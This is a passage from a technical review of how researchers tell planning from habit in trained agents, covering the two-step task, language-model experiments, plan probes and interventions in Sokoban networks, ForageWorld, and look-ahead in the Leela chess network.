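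The corrected analysis still assumes that a habit responds to the same situation at the start of every trial, namely a choice between A and B. But the events of the last trial can be part of the situation too. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent, which they called "reward-as-cue", that learns a separate model-free response to each of four situations:

- after a reward in X, choose A
- after a reward in Y, choose B
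- after no reward in X, choose B
- after no reward in Y, choose A

In the worked example, the agent has just won money in Y, so it chooses B. It switches when the planner switches, but it never predicts where B will lead. Once it has learned the four responses, it doesn't need to change them when the good and bad states swap.

This habit is fairly easy to detect because only the last trial affects the agent's choice. A planner's values accumulate over many trials, so events from two, three or four trials ago also affect its choice, with older events mattering less. Researchers can measure these effects with a lagged regression, which estimates how strongly each earlier trial predicts the current choice.

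A "latent-state" agent also passes that check. It keeps a running estimate of whether X or Y is currently the good state, and it follows a fixed rule of choosing A if X is probably good and B if Y is. Suppose it is 80% confident in X and then gets a reward in Y. Under the reduced task's probabilities, and ignoring the small chance of a swap, its confidence in X falls to 50%. A second reward in Y lowers that to 20%, and the agent switches to B. The influence of past trials fades gradually, as it does for the planner, and in the simulations the agent won about as often as the planner did.

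Some algebra shows why the imitation is so good. If p is the probability of a common transition, the planner's comparison between A and B is

Q(A) − Q(B) = (2p − 1) × (V(X) − V(Y))

With p fixed at 0.7, this is 0.4 times the difference between X and Y. In the worked example, it is 0.16 before the reward and −0.04 after it. The sign depends only on which state is better, so the planner's calculation reduces to the rule "choose A if X is better", which a habit can store. An agent that follows the stored rule may have a sophisticated estimate of the hidden state, but its action is still reflexive because it doesn't compare the consequences of A and B when it chooses.

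With enough data, you can tell the two agents apart by fitting both models to the choices and seeing which fits better. Akam and colleagues did this with ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. The differences were small, and they warn that real experiments have less data and subjects whose strategies match neither model exactly. Networks can easily run 100,000 trials, so the shortage of data is not much of a problem for them, but the mismatch between strategies and models still is.

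Akam and colleagues also doubt that such habits explain most of the human results, because people usually do only about 200 trials and the experimenters explain the transitions to them beforehand. A demanding second task normally weakens the model-based pattern, but after substantial extra training the pattern persists despite the second task. They suggest that the training may have replaced planning with a latent-state habit. These reasons for doubt apply much less to a network, since its training may include many thousands of episodes with the same transitions.

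The proposed remedy is to reverse the transitions from time to time, so that A leads mostly to Y. In the equation, p drops below 0.5 and the sign flips. A reward in Y then becomes a reason to choose A, and the stored rule gives the wrong answer. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version for mice in which the transition probabilities change over time. Reversals make the habit harder to learn, but an agent could still learn four responses, one for each combination of good state and transition direction, if its training included all four.

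### The successor representation

Stored predictions can also imitate planning. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, give the definition as

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

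M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s. The indicator 1(sₜ = s′) equals one when the agent is in s′ at time t and zero otherwise, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. The agent gets the value of s by multiplying each expected number of visits by the reward in that state and adding up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

In the two-step task, such an agent could store 0.7 visits to X and 0.3 visits to Y for option A, and the reverse for B, if we ignore the discount. When the value of Y rises to 0.9, multiplying visits by values gives 0.83 for A and 0.87 for B, so the agent switches to B as quickly as a planner would. It also adapts to a reversal of the first transition about as well as a planner, since both must experience the new transition before they can use it.

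A task with one more stage separates a planner from the successor agent. Suppose A leads to X and then to room P, while B leads to Y and then to room Q, and only P contains a reward. The experimenter then places the agent directly in X and in Y, where it finds that X now leads to Q and Y now leads to P. Back at the start, a planner follows the links one at a time, predicts that B will end in P, and chooses B. The successor agent's learning rule updates only the predictions for states it has just left, so it still predicts that A will end in P and chooses A. LoCA also lets the agent discover a change without passing through the starting point.

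The successor agent is not clearly reflexive or deliberative. Its choice depends on predicted consequences, but it worked out most of the prediction earlier, from its own past behaviour. Akam and colleagues compare it to their latent-state agent because both approximate planning with less computation. Like Dolan and Dayan, they prefer to speak of a spectrum.

### A recurrent network with frozen weights

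In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind tested a trained network on the task. The recurrent network had 48 memory units and received its last action and last reward as inputs. They trained it with a model-free method on many episodes of ten trials each. Common transitions happened 75% of the time. One second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these rates were randomly assigned to the two states at the start of each episode.

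Wang and colleagues call this approach meta-reinforcement learning. The slow training procedure adjusts the weights across episodes, while the network learns to adapt within an episode using only its memory. They tested the network with its weights frozen and its memory cleared at the start of each episode, and its choices still showed the model-based pattern. Without the reward as an input, it performed at chance.

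The network may have learned to plan. Its weights could hold the transition probabilities, its memory could hold the current values of the two states, and it could combine them at each choice. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a family of planning algorithms. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives a theoretical account of when model-free training will favour thinking, which it interprets as extra steps of policy improvement before acting.

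The network may instead have learned a reflex over its recent history, like the latent-state agent. Wang and colleagues suspect that it did, and the design of the task makes this plausible. At the start of an episode, either state is equally likely to be the good one. A single reward in a state makes that state 90% likely to be the good one, and a single failure makes the other state 90% likely to be the good one. Four simple responses to the last outcome would therefore do very well in a ten-trial episode. The transitions were also the same in every episode, so training gave the network no incentive to represent them separately from its responses.

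A fair behavioural test needs a new network trained on changing transitions. Reversing the transitions for this network would not distinguish planning from habit, because a planner whose model of the transitions is stored in its frozen weights would keep using the old ones and fail just as a habit would.

Suppose there are six first-stage options, each leading to a different one of six states. There are 720 ways to pair them, so we could train on half and test on the rest. In each test episode, the network would first try every option and see where it leads, with no rewards. It would then start directly in one of the states, find a reward there, and afterwards choose among the six options. No option has led to a reward in that episode, so the network has no rewarded choice to repeat, and the right option for reaching a given state differs between pairings.

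If the network chose correctly on pairings it had never trained on, it would have combined two facts that it learned separately, which a fixed response to the reward's location could not do. It might do this with a general lookup, "choose the option that came before this state", but that lookup amounts to predicting a consequence one step ahead, so whether to call it planning is mostly a question of terminology. Adding another stage and changing one of its links, as with rooms P and Q, would show whether the network chains its predictions or stores them already combined.

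### Two-step results in language models

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022), the first prominent result with a language model, presented the task as a story about spaceships, planets and aliens who trade treasure or junk. Binz and Schulz ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each. After a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its first choice if it had found treasure, and more likely to repeat it if it had found junk. They concluded that GPT-3 relied on a deliberate, model-based approach. They found this hard to reconcile with its performance on three puzzles, where it gave the tempting wrong answer every time.

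The habits that Akam and colleagues simulated would produce the same two effects. The story also makes these habits unusually easy to learn, because each first-stage option is a spaceship "to planet X" or "to planet Y". A model that associates treasure with the name of the planet where it appeared would pick the right spaceship without knowing the transitions. Daw and colleagues avoided this problem by using meaningless characters. A general tendency to repeat options, which Binz and Schulz found in GPT-3 in another task, is a less likely explanation. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, such a tendency raised all the stay probabilities without creating an interaction.

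*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments, including this one. Larger models behaved in a more model-based way, and GPT-4 scored well above the average person. In five models, an instruction to reason step by step before answering raised the model-based score by 65% on average, and an instruction to first step back and identify the relevant principles raised it by 119%. This suggests that the extra text changed how the models chose, although a latent-state habit could also benefit from a written tally of where the treasure has been.

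Whether the task can distinguish a planner from a model-free learner depends on the version used. Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a version in which each choice always leads to the same state, so there are no rare transitions on which the two would disagree. A model-free learner that takes future rewards into account fitted Llama's choices better than one that considers only the immediate reward, and far better than simple repetition. The researchers didn't test how well a planner fitted the choices, so the result doesn't show that Llama was model-free. In a separate task without rewards, Llama read a long random walk through a network of connected points, and some of its internal features correlated strongly with a successor representation. That is a reason to take the successor representation seriously as an explanation of planner-like choices in language models.

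All of these models are old by now, and the two-step task may have been in their training text. Binz and Schulz raise the same concern about the famous puzzles they used, and found that small changes of wording could cause GPT-3 to make mistakes. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that generating experiments by program reduces the risk, and it does stop a model from memorising a particular sequence of trials. But descriptions of the two-step task, including what a model-based participant does after a rare transition, had been in print since 2011. A model could have learned the right response from them and applied it as a habit.

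Some recent models have been trained on people's choices in such experiments. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments that includes 91,500 two-step trials from 306 people. Centaur, a language model trained on Psych-101 to predict human choices, could reproduce a typical mixture of planning and habit simply because it had learned what people tend to do.

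*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises such interpretations of Centaur by asking which mechanisms the task requires. It lists learning from feedback, an evaluation that uses the transition structure, and a memory that connects the first choice to the outcome. If performing the task only means making the planner's choices, the transition requirement is too strong, because the latent-state agent makes very similar choices without using transitions to evaluate A and B.

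The test can also miss real planning. When Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that kept revising its transition estimates from the last few trials, its interaction became weaker and its choices looked partly model-free. A language model that has to work out the transitions from 20 rounds of text could easily be revising its estimates in the same way, so a low score doesn't show that it chose by habit.

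### Which controls exclude which imitations

Each imitation has a weakness that a suitable control can expose.

| What imitates a planner | Control that exposes it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A simple model-free learner whose values already differed before the trial | A term for correct choices in the analysis | With drifting rewards, the term must reflect the size of the difference |
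| Fixed responses to the last outcome | A lagged regression | A habit with a longer memory passes |
| Fixed responses to an estimate of the good state | Model comparison on many trials, and transition patterns that training left out | Training on every pattern allows a larger set of fixed responses |
| A successor representation | A changed link further along, which the agent discovers without making the first choice | A frozen policy must be able to learn the change through its memory |
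| Association between names, or a memorised description of the task | Arbitrary labels, a new story and altered rules | A failure may come from the unfamiliar wording |

Held-out transition patterns are a sensible first test for a trained policy, because they expose both simple and sophisticated habits. The statistical corrections take less work, but a latent-state habit passes all of them except the model comparison, which only works if the candidates include the strategy the policy uses. When two strategies make the same choice on every available trial, more behavioural data cannot distinguish them, and researchers have to examine the network's internal activity.

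## Can a plan be read inside a network and watched as it changes?

Much of what researchers know about plans inside networks comes from the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player walks around a small warehouse and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a single careless push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels are ten by ten squares, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. A program generates enough levels that a network can train on 900,000 of them and still be tested on new ones.

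### The DRC network and the claim that it plans

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the network that most of this research examines. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs through them three times for each move. Each run is called a "tick". Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for each square of the board, and the layer updates a square's numbers mainly from that square and its eight neighbours. Detailed information about a distant wall therefore has to spread from square to square, although a shortcut passes board-wide averages and maxima to every square. The memory carries over to the next move, so an unfinished computation can continue while the agent walks.

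Guez and colleagues trained the network on reward alone, without a model of the game or a search procedure, and claimed that it had learned to plan. They defined planning by behaviour, questioning whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly because of how it works inside. They looked for three abilities a planner should have: solving unfamiliar levels, learning from few examples, and improving with more thinking time.

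After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels. The best competitor, a large network without memory, solved 96%, and a network built to simulate possible futures solved 84%. When DRC(3,3) trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points. With seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by only 3.5%. Adding up to ten thinking steps at the start improved its performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

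These results rule out memorised solutions, but a network with many flexible habits might also solve new levels. Extra time could help such a network too, if it needed several ticks just to process the whole board. Whether DRC compares consequences when it acts depends on what happens inside the network.

### Arrows on a board

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) network and looked for plans in its memory. They let it play 3,000 levels and recorded its memory after every move. They then gave each square its box-push label and a second label for the direction from which the agent next stepped onto it. Each label is one of four directions or "never", and they could determine it only from the rest of the game.

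For each kind of label, the researchers trained a probe to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers in the network's memory for that square. The probe calculates a weighted sum for each of the five possible labels and picks the label with the highest sum. It has only 160 weights, so it can't compute much by itself. As a check, the researchers trained other probes on the network's input, the board, and these did far worse. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped the input probes a great deal but hardly helped the memory probes, so the network evidently stores what it will do on a square at that square's own place in memory.

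Bush and colleagues scored the probes by F1, averaged over the five labels. The F1 score for a label is high only if a probe finds most squares with that label and rarely assigns it wrongly. Accuracy would be misleading, because a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about most squares.

When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The box routes contained fewer mistakes than the agent's own walking path, and most mistakes disappeared after a few moves. One level showed a clear case of re-planning. The arrows first led from two boxes to the same target, which was the only one the upper box could reach. During the fourth and fifth ticks, before the agent's second move, the arrows for the lower box switched to another target.

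The F1 score does not measure such changes, however. It compares the plan read by the probe with what the agent eventually did. If a probe correctly reads a plan to push a box left, and the network later changes the plan to push it right, the first reading counts as an error. A low score early in a level may therefore come from a bad probe, an incomplete plan or a plan that later changed. The score is also available only after the game ends, which limits its use for live monitoring.

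### Thinking steps in front of a corridor

Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps in 1,000 levels, giving the network 15 extra ticks. The F1 score rose over these ticks, so the plan came closer to what the agent would later do.

They also built levels where short-sighted play fails. One box and its target are at the far end of a corridor. A second target is in the corridor's only entrance, with a second box right beside it, and the agent starts next to that box. Pushing it onto the target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push the box out of the way first.

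When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. It needed two thinking steps to do so when the corridor was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. The arrows show that the delay grew because the agent's planned path started at the far end of the corridor and extended back towards the entrance. When the path reached the entrance, the planned push of the nearby box changed from "onto the target" to "out of the way". In the examples with the longest corridors, the agent failed every level without thinking time and solved all of them after five thinking steps.

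This result is more informative than a general improvement with time. A network that only needed longer to process the board would be less likely to change this particular push at the moment the path reached the entrance.

Bush and colleagues also examined the network every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. Thinking steps began to help reliably only once the probes could read the plan well. The two could have developed together for some other reason, so the researchers also altered the plan directly.

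### Edits that force a longer route

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The intervention added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. The researchers counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random numbers of similar size.

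| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's path, the standard deviation across the five random sets was at least 32 percentage points in every layer. Some random edits probably disrupted the short route enough for the agent to take the other one. The box result in layer 1 is therefore fairly weak evidence, but the layer 3 result (80.6% against 4.1%) is hard to explain unless the network uses this information to choose its pushes.

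The edit marked only the first square of the long route, and the network had to complete the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, arrows along the whole route appeared in the network's memory.

Another experiment used edits to improve play. Without thinking time, the agent solved none of 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap. Adding an arrow that led it into the corridor made it solve levels it otherwise failed, as did thinking steps. This path edit worked well in layer 2, but an arrow that pushed the nearby box aside did no better there than random numbers. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the path edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its path and its pushes in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. If so, a probe on a single layer could read a plan before the network has resolved such a conflict.

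### Walls that appear and disappear

None of the training levels changed during play, so a wall appearing mid-level was new to the network. In five handmade levels, Bush and colleagues added a wall after the first move, blocking the route the network had planned for a box. In all five, the arrows changed over the following moves to show a route around the wall. In one level, the plan changed from pushing the central box straight down to pushing it left, down and then right.

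In five other levels, Bush and colleagues removed a wall to open a shorter route. The plan changed in three of them and stayed the same in two. They conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops searching for better ones. The timing loosely fits this, but five chosen examples can't establish a pattern. The plan changed in both levels where the wall was removed after the first move, in one of the two where it was removed after the second, and not in the one where it was removed after the third.

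A planner that reconsiders only when its route is blocked will look rigid in a test that offers it a better route. If a network keeps its plan after a wall is removed, that is therefore poor evidence that it is acting from habit, especially if it also finds a way around new walls.

The network also formed routes on boards without an agent, where no action was possible, so a readable plan won't necessarily be carried out. On some of these boards, the plan faded after many steps.

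### Prediction and control on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar experiments on another DRC(3,3) network, using difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. They skipped the first five moves of each level, when the plan is still forming. Their probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the agent's direction reached an F1 score of 72.3%.

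They also edited the plan more selectively. If h is the list of numbers in the network's memory at a square and p is the list of weights that the probe uses for one direction, then h · p is the probe's score for that direction. The edit is

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level α. If the score is already that high, the edit does nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

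On average, the box edits changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the intended push would have left a box stuck against a wall. The researchers therefore calculated a best-case figure of 82.5%, which counts a success if the edit can produce any of the three alternative directions without getting the box stuck this way. For edits to the agent's own direction, the average was 7.1% and the best case was 20.7%.

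The best-case figure is a fairer measure of whether the box plan controls behaviour, because it excludes pushes that there was good reason to avoid. The average is more useful for steering the agent to an arbitrary square. Neither figure is directly comparable with the rates Bush and colleagues reported, which count whole levels solved by a prescribed route.

When the researchers stopped editing after imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. A memorised sequence would more likely have continued to the end. Relying on prediction alone can mislead, since the agent-direction probe predicted movements quite well, but using it to edit the network had little effect on them.

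### Walking in circles

Six thinking steps at the start raised this network's success rate by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly with more than 16. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. Without it, the network failed some levels that it could otherwise solve. In those failures, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early and often blocked the rest of the solution.

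The network also delays its first push on its own. Sometimes the agent walks in a small circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, which Taufeeque and colleagues call "pacing". Although each move slightly reduces the reward, they propose that training encouraged pacing because it gives the network time to improve its plan before an irreversible push.

Most of the 13,702 cycles recorded on medium-difficulty levels began within the first five moves. On the hard levels, plans at the start of a cycle had an F1 score of about 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other levels. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per move during cycles and 0.60 outside them, while the plan grew by 2.03 squares per move during cycles and 1.37 outside them.

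The speed difference alone is weak evidence of a deliberate delay. The researchers compared moves at the same point in a level, but the plans in cycles started worse and so had more room to improve. The measure also doesn't distinguish re-planning from extending a plan.

The interventions are more convincing. When the researchers made the network think for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another experiment, they replaced each cycle with the same number of thinking steps, during which the agent stood still. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original course for 30 moves or more. The cycles therefore did little beyond giving the network time to compute.

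Finally, the researchers trained new networks with an extra action for standing still, which in some versions carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent cycling or standing still stayed roughly constant. All this suggests that most cycles occur because they give the network time to compute, though the researchers accept that a small share may be accidental.

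### Path channels and extension kernels

A probe is separate software that researchers train, and it may pick up information that merely accompanies the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore read the plan directly from the network's memory. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all squares. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as path channels. In a path channel for "right", for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go right.

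To test this reading, they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier moves but let the network recalculate those channels from the current board. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

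Editing the box channels changed the action as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% at best for the probes. Editing the channels that represent the agent's own movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The researchers conclude that the earlier probes had given weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it.

Two boxes may cross the same square at different times and in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second push, and its value passes to a short-term channel once the first push is over. A probe trained to identify only the next push off a square misses the second push until the first is complete. Someone who simply compares arrows could then mistake the second push for re-planning.

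The researchers then traced how a route forms. It starts as a few active squares next to the boxes and targets. Small grids of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, then lengthen it. If the "right" channel is active on a square, a forward kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would land. A backward kernel extends the route from the target towards the box. Other kernels continue the route around a corner, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight. These kernels contain part of a model of the game, because they encode where each push would take the box.

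Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. When a route runs into an obstacle, the same kernels carry the negative value back along the route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge. This form of backtracking is the closest anyone has come to seeing how one plan replaces another in these networks.

If several directions remain active on the same square, they suppress each other until only the strongest is left. One test used a level with two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both were active at first, but within the next two moves only the one with the slightly higher value remained. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

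As a further check, they multiplied the weights of the extension kernels by 1.4. The network could then hold longer routes together and solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. They also found the kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

This mechanism may explain the results with altered walls. A new wall puts a negative value on the planned route, and that value spreads backward and removes the route. Removing a wall leaves the existing route in place, and a better route has to grow while the old one suppresses it. This explanation is speculative, since the wall experiments used a different trained network.

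### Does the network search?

In their first paper, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that the network searches, because they had found no rival plans or plan values. If it searched the way A*, a standard search algorithm, does, it should need more thinking steps in positions where A* has to examine more possibilities, but it did not. They note that the network could still be searching with different rules of thumb.

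The later paper, like Bush and colleagues, describes the process as a bidirectional search, and its evidence fills part of the gap. In the level with two equal routes, rival plans are present together, and the competition between directions shows how the network selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the values in the path channels to Q, the stored value of an action, because the channel values favour routes that lead to a target and count against routes that hit an obstacle.

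The resemblance is only partial. Training subtracts 0.1 points of reward for every move, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the channels don't record length. The agent usually takes a shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner and it reaches the box first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. When two routes are otherwise equal, the choice depends on a fixed bias in the weights.

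This counts as search under the strict definition only if a growing piece of a route counts as a "plan" and the strength of a channel counts as a "value". That question matters less for telling habit from deliberation than how the network builds the route. It does so for a level it has never seen, by predicting where each push would take the box, and it drops the route if it hits an obstacle. Replaying a memorised sequence of movements would involve none of these steps. The network's behaviour is deliberative in the sense used here, although it is much more thorough in checking whether a route works than in comparing how efficient the working routes are.

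Tests on larger levels with familiar rules also show that a network can plan on novel inputs but still fail when the plan has to be too long. The network's original output stage only fits 10-by-10 boards, so the researchers in the first paper replaced it with one based on probes. The altered network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than ten squares in both directions. It also solved zigzag corridors on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares, but none on boards of 16 by 16 or larger, however much computation time it had.

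### ForageWorld

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board and has one clear task. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in ForageWorld, where the agent sees only the 9 by 11 area around itself on a 96 by 96 grid and has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where the agent has eaten them, so it must leave and come back later. The layout changes in every episode, and they tested the agent with its weights frozen.

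The agent, a recurrent network with 512 memory units, first explored in widening loops and later returned to known places by direct routes. Fifty steps before it ate, it preferred to head for feeding places that it had visited recently and where it had seen many cows, and it avoided those where it had met more predators. A linear decoder trained to predict the agent's position from its memory did better than chance for positions 50 to 100 steps in the past or future.

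The researchers interpret this as evidence of planning without an explicit model of the world. The agent's choices suggest that it weighs several features of a place, but a habit that ties responses to remembered cows and predators can do that too. The decoding results are even harder to interpret, because an agent that regularly walks between a lake and a feeding place has a predictable future position whether or not it plans. The researchers compared their decoder with one that uses average displacement. This is a weak baseline, because a decoder could beat it using only the agent's present position and habitual routes.

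The ability to read positions from the network depends partly on how the researchers trained it. In addition to rewarding survival, they trained the network to report its current position. Without this second objective, decoding fell to chance, and performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones.

A plan, as Bush and colleagues define it, involves a sequence of actions, so decoding only a position also falls short of reading a plan. The evidence in ForageWorld comes from decoding and behaviour. Researchers could go further by changing the encoded destination and observing whether the agent walks somewhere else. They could also put a predator on the direct route to a feeding place and see whether the decoded future path changes before the agent turns.

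### How far the method reaches

The strongest results all come from small networks playing Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million parameters, and its memory is laid out like the board, so researchers know where to look for the plan for each square. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in DRC networks with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in one network of a more common design. They ran preliminary probes on a version of Pac-Man as well, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The evidence covers only a few architectures and tasks, apart from chess networks, which raise the separate question of look-ahead in a single forward pass.

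Every probe also requires researchers to decide in advance which plan elements to look for. Bush and colleagues guessed correctly that the network would store directions for each square. A household robot might instead plan in terms of rooms, objects or promises to people, and a probe for directions would miss even a detailed plan. Path channels reduce the dependence on probes, but researchers still labelled them by hand, with the rules of the game in mind, and could find no clear meaning for 21 of the 96. An alarm based on these methods would detect changes only in the parts of a plan that somebody had thought to look for.

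## Can a single forward pass contain look-ahead, and does the look-ahead decide the move?

The Sokoban networks build their plans over many ticks and carry them from one move to the next. The chess network Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, runs each position once through 15 layers and gives a probability for every legal move. None of its internal numbers carry over to the next position, so any look-ahead has to happen within those 15 layers.

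### How training packs a search into one pass

Leela normally works together with a search program. The network has two outputs, which share the same 15 layers. The policy output gives the move probabilities, and the value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses both to explore a tree of continuations. At each position s in the tree, it follows the move a with the highest

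Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value the search has found so far after this move, and P is the policy's probability for it. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a factor that grows slowly. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves with a high policy probability that the search has rarely tried. In a match, the program plays the move the search has tried most often.

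The policy learns from the search's visit counts, so it has to approximate the result of the search in one forward pass. If the search spends 600 of its 800 visits on a knight move, training pushes the policy's probability for that move towards 75%. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a version that learned from searches run with an earlier model. When Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran such a training search on chess puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, it typically stopped after a little over 800 visits.

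The network could predict the move chosen by the search either by learning which board patterns usually go with that move or by working out part of the continuation itself. The training signal doesn't settle which, because it contains the result of the search but not the lines examined. Playing strength doesn't settle it either. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any search, far better than most amateurs, but a network might also reach that level by using a very large stock of patterns.

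### Three experiments on future moves

Jenner and colleagues looked for positions that pattern recognition alone would probably not solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. Leela receives only the starting position and must output the knight move.

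In the first experiment, the researchers made a small change to each puzzle's board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move for Leela but hardly affected the small network's preferences. They ran Leela on both boards and copied its internal numbers for one square, in one layer, from the changed board into the run on the original. If the correct move then became less likely, the original numbers for that square held information Leela needed.

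In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land became important (h4 in the example), although nothing happens there until two moves later. The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10 (of layers 0 to 14), the transplant at this square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. At the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle, the average reduction was only 0.55.

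The second experiment disabled a single link between two squares. Leela's layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. Each head has 4,096 links, one for every pair of squares, and the whole network has about 1.5 million. In one head, the experiment set to zero the link that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Disabling the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

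A related test examines more directly whether the network predicts consequences. Some heads link squares that a particular piece could move between, such as "rook heads" and "knight heads". When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except back to the square it came from. The network could still represent the move but had trouble using what the rook would do from there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

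The third experiment trained a probe to identify the square of the third move from Leela's internal activity, given the square of the first move. It was 92% accurate. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so it wasn't working out the answer by itself. On its own, this would be fairly weak evidence of look-ahead, because a network that had memorised "sacrifice the knight, then mate with the rook" as one pattern would also contain the third move. The interventions show that the choice of the first move depends on the information about the third.

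All these results concern hard puzzles that Leela solved, and the researchers don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where disabling the special link had less effect than disabling all the other links in the same attention head.

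### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network for look-ahead to later moves. Transplants at the square of the fifth move also affected the network's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move seems to be near the limit, since transplants at its square had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better on this network than on a random one.

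How much a future move mattered depended on the pattern of squares in the line. It mattered most when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move, and least when the future move itself landed where the opponent had just moved. Roughly the same ordering held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. Cruz infers that the network applies a general mechanism at several depths. Which heads were important also depended on whether the line ended in checkmate. These regularities fit both a reusable look-ahead procedure and a set of learned tactical patterns, and Cruz says the experiments cannot determine which the network uses.

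Deliberation also requires comparing alternatives, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how each would continue. Only 609 met all the conditions. Transplanting activity at the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move.

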